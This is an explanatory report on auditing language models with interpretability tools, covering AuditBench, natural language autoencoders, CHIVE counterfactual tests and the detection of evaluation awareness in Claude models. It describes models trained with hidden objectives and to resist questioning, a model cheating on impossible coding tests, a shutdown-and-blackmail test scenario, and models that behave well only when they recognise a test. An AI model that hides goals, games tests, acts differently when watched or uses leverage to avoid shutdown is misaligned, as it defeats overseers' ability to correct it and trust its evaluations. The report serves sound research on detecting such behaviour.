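|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Contrast | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Contrast | −3.8 points |

In the most favourable of the four set-ups, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four averaged about 51%. Most of the gain came from activation oracles and the steering vector based on confessions. The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit in any set-up.

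Scaffolded text continuation succeeded 86.6% of the time on the same models. It suits them especially well because they learned their behaviour from documents, and a model continuing plain text may produce something like the documents it was trained on. On models that learned from conversations and then had contrast training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

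The results surprised some readers because white-box tools should have had an advantage. The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning, but not to hide anything in their activations. In the comments on a forum post by Sheshadri and colleagues, one reader called the results a meaningful setback for using such tools in audits. Another replied that the results are evidence against today's white-box tools more than against the whole approach, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

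The comparison was also uneven. A scaffolded tool tried up to 100 new prompts at a time and could follow a hint, whereas three of the white-box tools gave a fixed set of readings. AuditBench therefore shows only that these particular white-box tools did worse than these particular black-box ones. A well-equipped auditor would want to know whether a white-box tool helps an agent that already has a scaffolded tool, but AuditBench didn't test this because each configuration added only one tool to chat.

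### A model that was sceptical of AI regulation

The SAE produced a few gains much larger than its average. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. It had learned this behaviour from documents and then went through imitation training.

| Tool | Runs that found the behaviour, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
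| Writing the first words of the answer, scaffolded | 15 |
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 15 |

An agent that only chatted with the model had no reason to ask about legislation. The SAE listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent using it to ask for the model's views on policy. The model's answers showed that it objected to rules on AI but not to rules in other fields.

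A difference as large as that between 1 and 8 out of 16 would rarely arise by chance. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because a tool had made a difference. The model was also one of 12 they had used to adjust their tools before the main test. For both reasons, the tools may have looked better on it than they would on an unfamiliar model. An agent without access to the activations could also do slightly better than any of the white-box tools listed here.

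None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. The scaffolded tool that made the model write users' messages revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

### Good evidence that did not help

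Before running the agents, the researchers gave a model each tool's output and a description of the hidden behaviour, and used it to judge whether the output would lead an investigator towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent find the behaviour.

The gap arose partly because agents made little use of some tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text, they never did so. The scaffolded version reliably exposed some behaviours models had learned from documents, but agents with the ordinary version found these in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the first words of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Scaffolding seems to have helped mainly by doing this work for them.

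Other tools gave so many false leads that agents neglected better methods. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. With the summaries, agents found deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but they found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

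Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. On a model that cheated on impossible coding tests, the SAE found features about the format of programming competitions. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave the model a test it could not pass honestly. They also misread black-box evidence from another model. Petri's summaries clearly described the model's enthusiasm growing during a conversation, but agents took this for flattery.

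Stronger agents might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A human expert might also have understood what the programming features meant. AuditBench measures how much a tool helps one small model with a limited budget, so a tool that failed there could still be useful to a better auditor. But a stronger auditor would probably also do better with chat alone, so the tool would have less room to improve its results.

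### How much depends on the planted models

AuditBench has no harmless models, so it cannot measure false positives. It also does not penalize an agent for making nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, although someone would have to investigate all ten in a real audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that included two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch than AuditBench's models.

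Planted models can also have faults that nobody intended. After the first round of AuditBench investigations, the researchers found that some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. The cause was an error in the data for contrast training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. The success rates given here come from the corrected version.

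Even without such errors, the way researchers plant a behaviour can strongly affect how well a tool works. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and made sure models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Some models were still much easier to interpret than others. The ranking of the training methods by how easy their models were to interpret changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model.

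They also trained other models to imitate the first group's answers. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators. Models that picked up the habit during a more realistic version of ordinary training were also often hard to interpret. The tools worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the habit, but auditors of a new model may not have such a version. The models were far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

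Black-box results also depend on the test model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more readily a test model stated its planted bias, the more often a black-box audit succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. A benchmark would therefore favour black-box tools if most of its models readily stated their biases, and white-box tools if most had unusually clear internal traces of them. Nobody knows which kind of model is closer to one that develops a fault by accident.

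### Turning activations into sentences

An SAE leaves the auditor with a list of features to interpret, and an activation oracle needs a question. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, writes a description of an activation without being asked anything specific. It consists of two more copies of the model under investigation, and works as follows:

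1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations h from one position in a text and writes a short description of them.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Call its attempt ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. The verbaliser becomes more likely to write the kinds of description that led to a close match.

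The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation).

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The study's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting style. The reconstructor did only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

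In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a carrot. The autoencoder's description of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model later ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the model's word choice.

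### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden-objective game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In earlier rounds, success had depended on the training data, which explicitly described the hidden objective. This time, some agents had no access to that data, and the researchers trained the autoencoder and an SAE on general text that did not include it.

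Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the unwanted chocolate and applied the autoencoder to the answer. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the behaviour an example of known biases in reward models. The autoencoder had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea connecting them.

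This is the clearest case so far of an interpretability tool helping an auditor in a way that chat and the other tools did not. The result also fits what the autoencoder is supposed to do. With it, the agents were better at working out what the model's odd habits had in common, though they did not find significantly more of those habits.

Results were more mixed for agents that could search the training data. The autoencoder raised their success rate when they had all of the data, but not when they had only the part containing the invented documents, because they already did well by searching alone. The agents with less data did better overall, because those with all of it mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

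The choice of layer probably helped the autoencoder. The researchers applied it to a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer often included references to the model's individual biases but never to the idea of reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose, and training an autoencoder for every layer would take a lot of compute.

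The grading may also have affected the results. The researchers changed an earlier set of grading rules because it gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals. They had good reason to, and two of them graded 22 reports by hand to check the new rules, but the change would tend to favour a tool that reads activations.

It is also unclear whether the autoencoder was reading the hidden objective from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed model, so it had learned from the same invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their training drew out knowledge that the model already had. Some of that knowledge may have come from the verbaliser's own weights, just as a model that doesn't disclose its objective as an assistant may reveal something about it when writing in another role. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants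 to find the objective, but it would matter to someone who relied on the descriptions as a record of what the model was processing at a given moment.

An agent with the autoencoder still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the agents investigated the same flawed model in every run. Anthropic calls the game a toy version of the problem and says it interprets the results cautiously.

### Invented details

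The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Anyone can catch that kind of error by checking the prompt, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were right more often than statements about details. A description of a passage on Korean history, for instance, might correctly give the subject but name a king or a source that the passage did not mention. Statements were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and try to confirm anything important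 by another method. They tested these rules only on statements about the text, so the rules may not work as well for statements about the model's reasoning.

The reconstructor helps only a little in checking whether statements in a description are true. Removing a true statement usually degraded the rebuilt activations more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to tell whether any particular statement was true. Longer training did not reduce the share of false statements.

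In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training method itself is the problem. Rebuilding an activation requires a description that picks it out from others, and a false description can do that. A visitor told to look for "the house with the red door" will find the right house even if the door is orange, as long as no other door on the street is close to red. They compare these descriptions to a model's written reasoning, which can sound like a report of how the model reached its answer without being one.

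*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites some evidence for this view. Chalnev tested a closely related tool and found that a description identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mainly as evidence that the rebuilding worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his tool did.

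A good rebuilding score doesn't prove that a description is true. This doesn't mean that the descriptions are usually false, and the rhyme experiment is evidence that at least some of them are true. Auditors need tests in which someone knows the right answer.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes several such tests for a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one, Qwen had to infer facts about a writer, such as their native language, from a text. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when given the text itself. The activations therefore held information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. An auditor who can consult a stronger model may gain little from reading a weaker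 one's activations.

More training did not always make the descriptions more useful. All test scores rose over the first 100 training steps, but some then fell even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser gradually drops information that an auditor would want but that does little to help rebuild the activations. Repeating the surrounding text, for example, can improve the rebuilt activations without telling the auditor anything new.

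The researchers reduced the false statements by adding a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded statements that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. This made the checkable statements considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training goal instead. Its method models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than rebuilding a single one, and uses this to train the verbaliser. This limited the growth of invented details in three families of models.

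Autoencoders are also limited by the compute they need. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every word of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to read, and they could miss the one that matters. Averaging the activations over a longer passage takes less compute, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it can obscure information that appears at only one point.

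Everything they tried improved results very little on one test, which measured whether the autoencoder could show if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That depends on what the model would have said without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances, and they cite an earlier test in which autoencoders and similar tools did not improve predictions of this.

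## Predicting how a model will respond to a changed input

Someone who knows why a model did something should be able to predict what it would do if the cause were removed. If a person thinks a film-review model relied on praise for the special effects, they can predict its answer to the same review without that praise, then run the model to check. A simulatability experiment measures how accurately people make such predictions with and without seeing an explanation. The experimenter only has to know what the model does with the new input, not why it produced the original output, so the test also works on behaviour that nobody deliberately built into the model.

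### Five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulatability tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

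- LIME listed the words or facts with the largest estimated effect on the output.
- Anchor gave a rule that was usually enough to produce the same output, such as the presence of a particular word.
- A prototype explanation showed the known example that the model found most similar to the input.
- A decision-boundary explanation changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- A composite explanation combined the other four.

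In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They then made the prediction again with an explanation of the original output.

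Explanations can easily reveal the answer in such tests. LIME's display included the model's predicted probability, so a student could have read the model's output from it. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed students explanations for the inputs they were tested on. They also chose the inputs so that the model got half of them wrong, which kept students from doing well by giving the correct answer instead of the model's.

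The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It groups the same predictions first by task and then by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
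| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on income records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test produced statistically significant gains. With 20 comparisons, one significant result could easily arise by chance. No students repeated the predictions without explanations, so practice may also have contributed to the gains. But most estimates had a margin of error of around ten points, so the study could have missed useful effects.

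Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. These ratings did not predict whether a student's next answer would be right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

In one of the failures, the model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. Knowing that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating did not tell students what would happen without it. After seeing explanations of different types, students got only seven of 13 predictions about this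 review right.

### When models explain themselves

Language models can describe their reasons in words, which might make their behaviour easier to predict. Hong and Roth found that such explanations improved the scores of language-model judges by 15 to 30 points. They also ran a smaller test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

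Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the altered question, but they sometimes distracted people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which a participant took as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous. On the questions that people answered, the language-model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

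Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had better results, again with language models making the predictions. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly short profiles of patients, employees or customers that differed in one or two facts. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the share of the possible improvement that they achieved is

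(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is 30% of the possible improvement. The models' explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. However, in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

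Using a language model as the predictor can also make the scores misleading. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), some predictors were told only the task and the names of the possible categories. They matched the other model's outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets, where a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. The predictors were apparently making many of the same mistakes as the model, and explanations changed their predictions little.

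When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", the most successful explanation simply revealed which category each label stood for. That improved predictions without showing how the model worked. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good unless the same predictor does worse without it, and even then the explanation may only have revealed the answer.

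### Finding odd behaviour and testing its cause

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) applied this kind of test to interpretability tools. The paper's system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, and runs experiments to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE sampled 30 answers to the same prompt, and 26 misstated the range.

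An investigating agent, Claude Opus 4.6, then edited the prompt and sampled 30 new answers after each edit. When it renamed the two numbers to "a" and "b", one answer in 30 was wrong. Removing the surrounding code made little difference. Adding a comment that explained what the numbers did still left 73% of answers wrong. These experiments are good evidence that the misleading names caused most of the errors.

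Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims for a second agent to judge. One claim, for example, was that renaming the numbers would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by no more than 15, and excluded results in between. The false claims were plausible because each came from an explanation that the investigating agent had chosen to test.

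The second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) up to five times. With either autoencoder, each consultation could cover 32 positions in the text. The agent could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

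The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which compares the probabilities the agent gave to true and false claims. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three models as the predictor.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
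| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The tools also did not help with 1,497 claims about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers varied how often Opus could consult each tool and how much text the tool could cover, but the change in Opus's score on the Gemma claims stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

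The tools still gave no benefit when the researchers restored the claims they had excluded, for a total of 4,433 claims about Gemma. They had excluded claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects they could not reproduce.

### Detecting a concept and showing that it was the cause

The predictor did make some use of the tools. For the randomNum error, the natural language autoencoder's output included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor see that Gemma was relying on the names in the function rather than its arithmetic, and that renaming the numbers would therefore matter.

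Other readings misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer. The predictor therefore concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

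Overall, the tools made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The readings usually included both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but the conversation already showed both. The predictor needed the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search the natural language autoencoder's outputs for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour, and found them for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues pointing to a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions that Opus had made from the conversation alone raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

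An accurate reading of a concept is not evidence that the concept caused the behaviour. A model that worked out the range of randomNum correctly would also have read the words "max" and "min", and its activations might well represent them. The names' effect on the error is the difference between two rates:

(error rate with the original names) − (error rate with neutral names) = 26/30 − 1/30 ≈ 83 percentage points.

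A reading from the original conversation is evidence about what was happening when that conversation's names were present. To estimate the second rate, the predictor has to infer what the model would have done with other names.

Researchers can test the link by changing the activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they replaced a rabbit with a mouse in the description of a planned rhyme. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activation-based tools can identify which internal representations carry the effect of a prompt change. Its analysis covers only one setting and one kind of change. CHIVE's negative result applies to reading activations, so it does not show that changing them would fail.

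### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues chose the three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. The contrast with those games is smaller than it appears, because the SAE gave little benefit on AuditBench's models, and agents with the natural language autoencoder usually failed without the training data. Still, such tools had helped agents find some planted behaviours that they missed when they only chatted with the model.

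One explanation is that training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves an unusual concept in its activations. A model with a secret word, for example, may represent that word even when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, by contrast, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a name or a default setting, so it did not stand out.

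Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide evidence for this. They compared models before and after narrow training by running both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five positions, they averaged the difference

δ = h(after training) − h(before training),

where h is the model's activations. Adding δ to a model's activations made it write text resembling its training examples. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, brought up cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

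An agent that could see these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The results show that models with planted behaviours can contain clues that a naturally occurring fault might not leave. They don't show that every tool benefits from these clues, because the researchers' method requires the original model.

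The tasks also differed, because an auditor in a game has to think of what might be wrong with a model, whereas CHIVE's predictor received a specific cause and had to judge whether it mattered. A tool might be good at suggesting causes even if it can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because language models can often suggest the cause without a tool. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, and asked for five possible causes of each. The cause that the autoencoder had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and someone without a description would first have to notice the behaviour.

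### Simpler behaviour and harder cases

The behaviours in CHIVE, which included coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, were also simpler than many that worry safety researchers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations, but their experiment did not test this. They add that failure on simple behaviour with checkable causes is not encouraging for harder cases.

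A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked whether many of the behaviours might come from patterns in the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect. In one example, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows in all 30 answers when the cartoon was listed first, but in only four when it was listed last. The model's written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. If lists in the training data tended to begin with the best item, the model may have learned to favour whatever came first.

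Samuel Marks, who worked on both CHIVE and the original hidden-objective game, called CHIVE a fair test and said it had lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects them to be most useful where nobody can edit the prompt to remove the suspected cause. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it classifies the prompt as a test, and it is very hard to write a realistic prompt that it would not classify that way. In CHIVE, by contrast, the investigating agent could edit every cause, and a complete investigation cost only about $1 to $2 in model fees. When an overseer can do the same, running the edit is better than predicting its result.

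A reading would therefore be most valuable in the hard cases, where it is also hardest to check. The tools could still work better on those cases than on CHIVE's, but showing this would require separate evidence. CHIVE also had no human predictors, and a skilled person might interpret the same readings better than Claude did.

### Training models to predict their own responses

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They used about 37,000 such examples for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

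They then asked whether removing a hint would change the model's answer, a task the training had not included. The hint was either the user's own opinion on a moral question or a cue towards one option in a multiple-choice question. Each test had 300 cases, and removing the hint changed the answer in half of them. The published error rates imply the following accuracies.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
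|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that the hint had mattered, so its accuracy was close to chance. The larger model underestimated the influence of hints both before and after training. On new CHIVE cases, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. When the researchers included the cases with vague causes, the trained models did better than Opus by 0.015 and 0.033, so the score Opus got by reading the conversation was not the highest possible on those cases.

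The trained models may have learned their own general tendencies rather than how to inspect their internal states. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. The two studies used different tasks, and it is unclear which result is more general.

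An overseer would usually want the model to identify a cause that nobody had thought of, rather than answer yes or no about a proposed one. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to identify causes in written explanations. The larger model's accuracy at identifying when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident claims about effects were often wrong.

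## Interpretability evidence in decisions to release models

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues checked claims by editing the prompt and running the model again. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually can't check its conclusions about the model so directly. It wants to know how the model will behave with real users, but before release it has only tests, which the model may recognise as tests. Anthropic publishes a long document, called a system card, with each major model. The card describes the company's testing and often includes evidence from interpretability tools.

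In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether the card for Claude 4 Opus would have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive. The writer strongly doubted that it was, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card.

An interpretability tool that finds nothing wrong with a model is reassuring only if it would probably have found something in a dangerous one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass its tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that 5% estimate only to 4.7%. If an interpretability tool cut the dangerous model's pass rate to 50% and left the safe model's unchanged, a pass would lower the estimate to 2.7%.

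### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests

Anthropic tests whether its models are misaligned, meaning that they act against the intentions of the people they work for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to pass, with a misalignment rate of 0%. But Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a December 2025 talk that Sonnet was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested (Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Researchers call this "evaluation awareness", and it meant that Sonnet's good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

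Anthropic's interpretability researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested with a steering vector, a tool that some of AuditBench's agents also used. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on one stating that it was talking to a real user. The researchers subtracted this vector from the model's activations while running the misalignment tests.

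Nanda says that Sonnet then no longer seemed to treat the scenarios as tests, and that the researchers could measure its misalignment again. He does not say how often the steered model misbehaved, so his account is better evidence for the method than for any conclusion about Sonnet's character.

The 0% result was weak evidence because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can reveal a fault only in tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognised 95% of 1,000 tests, only 50 could have exposed a fault. Fifty clean results are compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 6%, compared with about 0.3% for 1,000 clean results.

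Sonnet's transcripts could not have shown how it would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. Anthropic could have tried to write more realistic tests, but the model might have recognised those too. Steering let the researchers change the suspected cause directly and compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

The comparison can still mislead. If misbehaviour increases, the model may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or the steering may have disrupted it. In AuditBench, honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have. Researchers can check for general disruption by subtracting a random vector of the same size. The two prompts also differ in more than one respect, since mentioning a real user may bring up ideas about people and their needs as well as suggest that the situation is real. If misbehaviour does not increase, either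 the model is well behaved or the steering failed to remove its suspicion that it was being tested.

The tool changed how strongly the 0% result counted as evidence. Anthropic released Sonnet, and Nanda does not say that the tool changed that decision.

### Suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not voice

Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic wanted to know how often they recognised a test without writing this down. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

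In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also finds compromising information it could use to blackmail him. In runs where the model did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, some descriptions of its activations still included statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic then measured how often such signs appeared elsewhere. They appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, although Claude never voiced any suspicion. They appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

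The ordinary conversations served as a control, like the harmless models in the sandbagging game. They show that the autoencoder does not find suspicion in every conversation. But they are an easy control, because most chats look nothing like a staged blackmail plot or a published programming problem. Real programming work that resembles a benchmark would be a harder control.

The comparison is also fair only if the researchers read about the same number of positions in each kind of text. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned testing, reading ten positions per text would produce a false sign in about 1% of texts, and reading 100 would produce one in almost 10%.

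As in the hidden-objective game, it is also unclear whether the descriptions show what the model was processing. The autoencoder may recognise a typical test from the subject of the text. A second model given only the transcript might guess that it came from a test for the same reason. If its guesses matched the signs in the autoencoder's descriptions, the 16% and 26% might reflect how artificial the tests looked more than the model's reasoning.

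Anthropic uses other methods to try to confirm what the descriptions suggest, but its announcement does not describe an independent check of these rates. The readings alone don't show that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. A natural check would be to suppress the suspicion, as researchers had done with Sonnet, and see whether the behaviour changed.

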